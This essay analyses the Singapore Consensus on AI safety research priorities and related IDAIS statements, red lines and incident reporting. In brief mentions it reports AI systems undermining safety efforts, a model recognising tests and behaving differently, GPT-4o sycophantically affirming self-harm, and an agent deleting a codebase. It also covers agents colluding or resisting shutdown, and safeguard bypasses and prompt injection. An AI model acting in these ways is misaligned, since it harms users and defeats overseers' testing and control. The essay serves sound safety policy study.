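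A defender of the Consensus could reply that its narrow scope let rivals and officials take part. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* support this in the case of American companies. Nobody signed the Ditchley or Beijing statements as an employee of a leading American AI developer, and only Sam Bowman of Anthropic did so for the Venice statement. Several such companies had staff at the Singapore meeting.

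The reply is weaker for Chinese scientists and for officials. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed in Beijing, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the proposals. The Venice signatories included Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at the Singaporean agency that ran the 2025 meeting, and Lam Kwok Yan, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute, both of whom later contributed to the Consensus. So some officials were willing to sign demands, although signing as an individual is easier than committing a government.

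The narrow scope may have helped Singapore in another way, because a small state can convene researchers more easily than it can get the United States and China to accept a licensing system. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports a discussion of what countries can do about AI safety when they don't control the most advanced technology. Eileen Donahoe, a former US diplomat, cited the Consensus as an example of a meaningful contribution.

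### The demands after Singapore

Most of the people who planned the Consensus continued to call for regulation elsewhere. Seven of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee, all but Luke Ong, had signed an IDAIS statement or co-written *Managing extreme AI risks*. In July 2025, less than three months after the Consensus came out, five of the eight (Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Xue and Zhang) signed a new IDAIS statement in Shanghai. The signatories warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' safety efforts and had shown a tendency to do so. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, systems that are safe by design, and verifiable global red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards. Focusing the red lines on actions avoids part of the difficulty with the Beijing wording.

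Two broader appeals followed in autumn 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released in September with the support of Bengio and Russell, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. In October, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This went further than the IDAIS statements, which would allow development if developers could show it was safe.

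Experts agree more readily on having red lines than on what they should be. In *Communications of the ACM*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says the global call represents "a very strong consensus". But participants at a meeting in Athens suggested red lines on subjects ranging from loss of control to autonomous weapons and human rights. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) notes that the specific proposals did not have full consensus.

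The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the meeting's warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories asked states to commit to working together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang signed the declaration and were also on the steering committee for the Singapore meeting a month later. The Singapore report covers the same threats, but its priorities are research tasks such as harder tests of AI's hacking ability and faster ways to patch vulnerable software.

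## What the Consensus added in 2025 and changed in 2026

The 2025 edition contained few ideas new to the field. The planning committee set out to combine existing proposals, and most of the research the edition cites on each topic was only a few years old. Compared with the agendas of 2015 and 2016, it gave much more space to assessing and measuring risk. It also covered monitoring the whole AI ecosystem and identified topics on which rivals could work together.

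### Measurement and ecosystem monitoring

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* begins its three research areas with risk assessment, which has seven sections. Hendrycks and colleagues had already asked for tests for dangerous capabilities in 2021, but the section on metrology, the science of measurement, was more unusual. Song and colleagues wrote that existing AI tests often fall short in three ways. A test may measure a system's skill at taking tests instead of the ability in question, its results may not carry over to real use, or it may fail to capture an abstract trait such as deception. They also considered methods from the insurance industry, which work well for risks that can be priced in money but can miss harm that arises when several risks combine. Others had already called for better measurement, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. He asked for a "science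 of evals" in January 2024, and Song and colleagues cite him.

Ecosystem monitoring tracks all the models, chips and AI-generated content in circulation, whereas ordinary monitoring tracks a single system. The 2025 edition listed seven topics, including watermarks for AI-made images, ways to trace where a model came from, and identity checks for agents that use websites. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, one of the committee's declared sources, had already covered much of this material.

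The main change was therefore who supported this work. By 2025, company employees, officials and academics from 11 countries were willing to contribute to a list that named these topics as priorities.

### Areas of mutual interest

The idea of areas of mutual interest comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper that appeared in the same month as the Singapore meeting. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four risks that countries such as the United States and China take on when they cooperate with a rival on safety research, and check four research areas against them. One difficult case is testing whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both sides may want to know the answer, but the tests involve national security information that could leak to the other side. Saad Siddiqui and Robert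 Trager, who co-wrote the paper, also contributed to the 2025 edition.

Song and colleagues gave particular research topics the label "area of mutual interest". They compared these topics to information about the cause of a plane crash, which helps both Boeing and Airbus prevent the next one but reveals little about how to build a better aircraft. In 2025, the label covered risk thresholds, some tests for dangerous capabilities, incident records, and reviews of how well companies manage risk.

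The comparison works best for accidents and is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because anyone who reads that a model can help design a pathogen also learns that such a model is possible. A state that plans cyberattacks could also benefit from a weakness its rival has not noticed, although Song and colleagues wrote that no country benefits when AI incidents occur.

The definition of an area of mutual interest became looser in 2026. In 2025, it meant work that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. Bengio and colleagues now define it as work that developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". The new definition includes more work, because a company may lose nothing by sharing and still have no reason to share. The label now also covers open-weight models, technical standards for agents, and chips that can verify that a country is keeping to an agreement.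 The clearest new case is shared filters for training data, because no developer gains from having instructions for biological weapons in its data, and a filter is easy to pass on.

Scientists from China and the West had already recognized that rivals have a common interest in AI safety when they called it a global public good in Venice in 2024. The Consensus specified which research topics this common interest covers.

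### Why the 2026 edition changed

The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee joined a larger steering committee of 14. Chinese companies were better represented than before, with contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. As in 2025, no contributor listed a US federal agency as an affiliation.

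Bengio and colleagues justify most of their changes by citing events since the first meeting. Anthropic had reported that attackers used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. New models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. In a public competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Chatbots had encouraged vulnerable users in harmful beliefs and plans, and some of these users killed themselves. The report also cites an estimate that the number of realistic AI-generated videos depicting child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. According to Unicef, 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

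Not all of these figures measure harm. The 60,000 exploits came from people invited to attack the systems, so they show how weak the safeguards were but not how often criminals got past them. A rise of 26,000% implies a small starting number, which the report does not give. The Unicef figure is more informative because it counts children.

### Changes in the four areas

Risk assessment shrank from seven sections to five but gained a passage on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Another new passage explains that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a system could behave. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed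 that a version of GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

In the development area, open-weight models now have their own section, whereas in 2025 they were mainly part of a paragraph on tampering. Bengio and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and note that anyone who downloads one can switch off its content filters and retrain it. The most promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. When O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards, their model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as models given standard safeguards after training. Methods that make a finished model "unlearn" such knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of retraining. Researchers do not yet know which other dangerous abilities data filtering would work for.

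The 2026 edition also has a section on agents and another on how they interact. In July 2025, an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. A language model is often more likely to carry out a harmful request as an agent than as a chatbot, so testing the chatbot can give false reassurance. In 2025, Song and colleagues mostly discussed how to test groups of agents for failures. The 2026 edition also calls for researchers to design agents that delegate safely and cooperate without colluding against people.

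The control area has a new warning about scalable oversight, a problem that has been on safety agendas since 2016. Bengio and colleagues point out that methods for supervising very capable systems could also help companies build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. They caution against "safetywashing", in which safety is the stated reason for research that brings no net safety benefit. The hardware passage no longer includes chips that could block unauthorised computing jobs.

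Societal resilience grew from a single paragraph to a fourth research area because, according to the report, rising misuse and malfunctions show that prevention alone is not enough. Some of its material, on ecosystem monitoring and incident response, was moved from the control area. The most important addition concerns companies' internal use of AI. Developers use their most capable models before releasing them, including to build new models and check their safety, and outsiders see little of this. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to measure how research work is divided between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert that work, and whether automated safety research keeps pace with automated capabilities research.

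### What lost its place

Several topics from 2025 no longer have their own passage. The new edition gives no reasons for removing them.

| Topic with its own passage in 2025 | Main report, 2026 | Companion report on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement science | No section, but better benchmarks remain a goal | Only methods for testing agents |
| Model editing | No section, though an overview still mentions it | Absent |
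| Resistance to distillation | Absent | Absent |
| Guaranteed safety by design | Short passage under verification | No direct counterpart |
| Off-switches | Absent | Covered by interruptibility |
| Corrigibility and agent foundations | Resistance to shutdown is something to measure | Partly covered by interruptibility |

Model editing means making a precise change to a model, for example to correct an unwanted behavior without broader retraining. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. It has ordinary uses, but outsiders can also use it to copy a closed model's abilities. The 2025 edition called for ways to detect and prevent such copying.

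In the 2025 edition, guaranteed safety by design covered three approaches: turning what a model has learned into code that people can prove correct, building reliable models of how an AI system affects its surroundings, and assembling systems from verified parts. The 2026 edition mentions all three in one sentence and describes current methods as neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems.

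The material on off-switches moved to the companion report, but most of the research on corrigibility did not. Interruptibility means putting the switch where the agent can't tamper with it. Corrigibility research studies how to build an agent that has no incentive to tamper with the switch, and whether it would stay that way if it modified itself. This difference matters most for a very capable agent, which might reach a switch that its designers thought was secure. The companion report explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue misaligned goals.

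### Ten principles for agents

The companion report sorts its ten principles by the stages of an agent's life:

- Design and development: *least privilege* (the agent has only the access its current task needs), *traceable identity* (others can tell which agent acted and for whom) and *auditability* (people can reconstruct what it did).
- Testing and deployment: *validated deployment* (tests and release criteria fit the agent's autonomy and its setting), *adversarial resilience* (it withstands attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page) and *multi-agent stability* (errors do not spread from one agent to others).
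- Operation and monitoring: *runtime assurance* (it still behaves as it did when approved), *interruptibility* (people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse it), *legibility* (people can understand its decisions) and *human oversight* (people decide at the points that matter most).

For each principle, the report describes existing rules and company practice. On interruptibility, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, and Singapore's agency recommends running the kill switch separately from the agent. IBM researchers propose a "containment ladder" that starts with slowing the agent's use of tools and ends with permanent shutdown. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, since stopping an agent does not restore files it has deleted.

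Much of the companion report is practical advice to developers, cloud providers and organisations that use agents. The report is neither a research agenda nor an expert statement. Its advice on what companies should do makes it closer to an expert statement than the main report is, but it does not ask governments to enforce that advice.

Much of its evidence comes from companies' descriptions of their own products. When several companies describe similar controls, that is good evidence that they agree on the design, but it does not show that the controls work. For example, Anthropic and Perplexity both warn that human oversight can weaken because people who see many approval requests start to accept them without checking. The principles also differ in maturity. Least privilege is long-established in computer security, while multi-agent stability is still largely a research problem.

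### Does the Consensus set priorities?

Both editions have "priorities" in their title, but neither ranks its topics, so a funder with money for only three projects could justify almost any three. Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but also say that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. Most likely, the contributors agreed on which topics to list but not on their order. Neither edition reports a poll of the contributors that could have shown how much they disagreed.

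The 2026 edition adds a guide for policymakers that lists the research experts consider most urgent in each of seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. The guide helps a health ministry or a cybersecurity agency find the relevant parts, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to prioritize mental health or loss of control.

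Some passages come closer to a ranking. For child safety, the guide describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. A government could conclude from this that getting companies to use existing tools would do more good than most new research. The main report also warns that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months.

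One reason not to rank everything is that defence in depth depends on having several layers. Another is that the best use of extra money depends on what others already fund, which is also a reason to publish evidence on which topics are neglected. The 2025 edition did so when it cited a survey by Delaney that found too little research on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to test whether safety methods can detect it. The 2026 edition has no passage on model organisms.

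### From incident reports to a pilot

The 2025 Consensus covered shared incident reporting in a passage on keeping records of what AI systems do. The 2026 version moved the topic to societal resilience, and the policy guide lists it among the needs common to all seven areas.

Singapore's government then took up both the aviation comparison and incident reporting. In September 2026, Teo said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Wong's proposal goes well beyond the Consensus, which doesn't call for a regulator.

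On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Wong made a more modest proposal for an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Interested countries and other parties could launch the pilot together (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, 2026).

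The pilot resembles what the Consensus had recommended, and officials from Teo's ministry contributed to both editions. This is not enough to show that one led to the other, because aviation is an obvious model for anyone designing an incident-reporting system.

EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot that would begin with shared categories of incident and a secure way to report them. It would also include near misses, which could reveal a weakness before it causes harm. The pilot is meant to supplement the safety information about leading models, most of which currently comes from their developers. A voluntary system may struggle to do this, because developers with embarrassing failures have the most reason not to report them. Norway and Finland said expert talks would follow but set no timetable.
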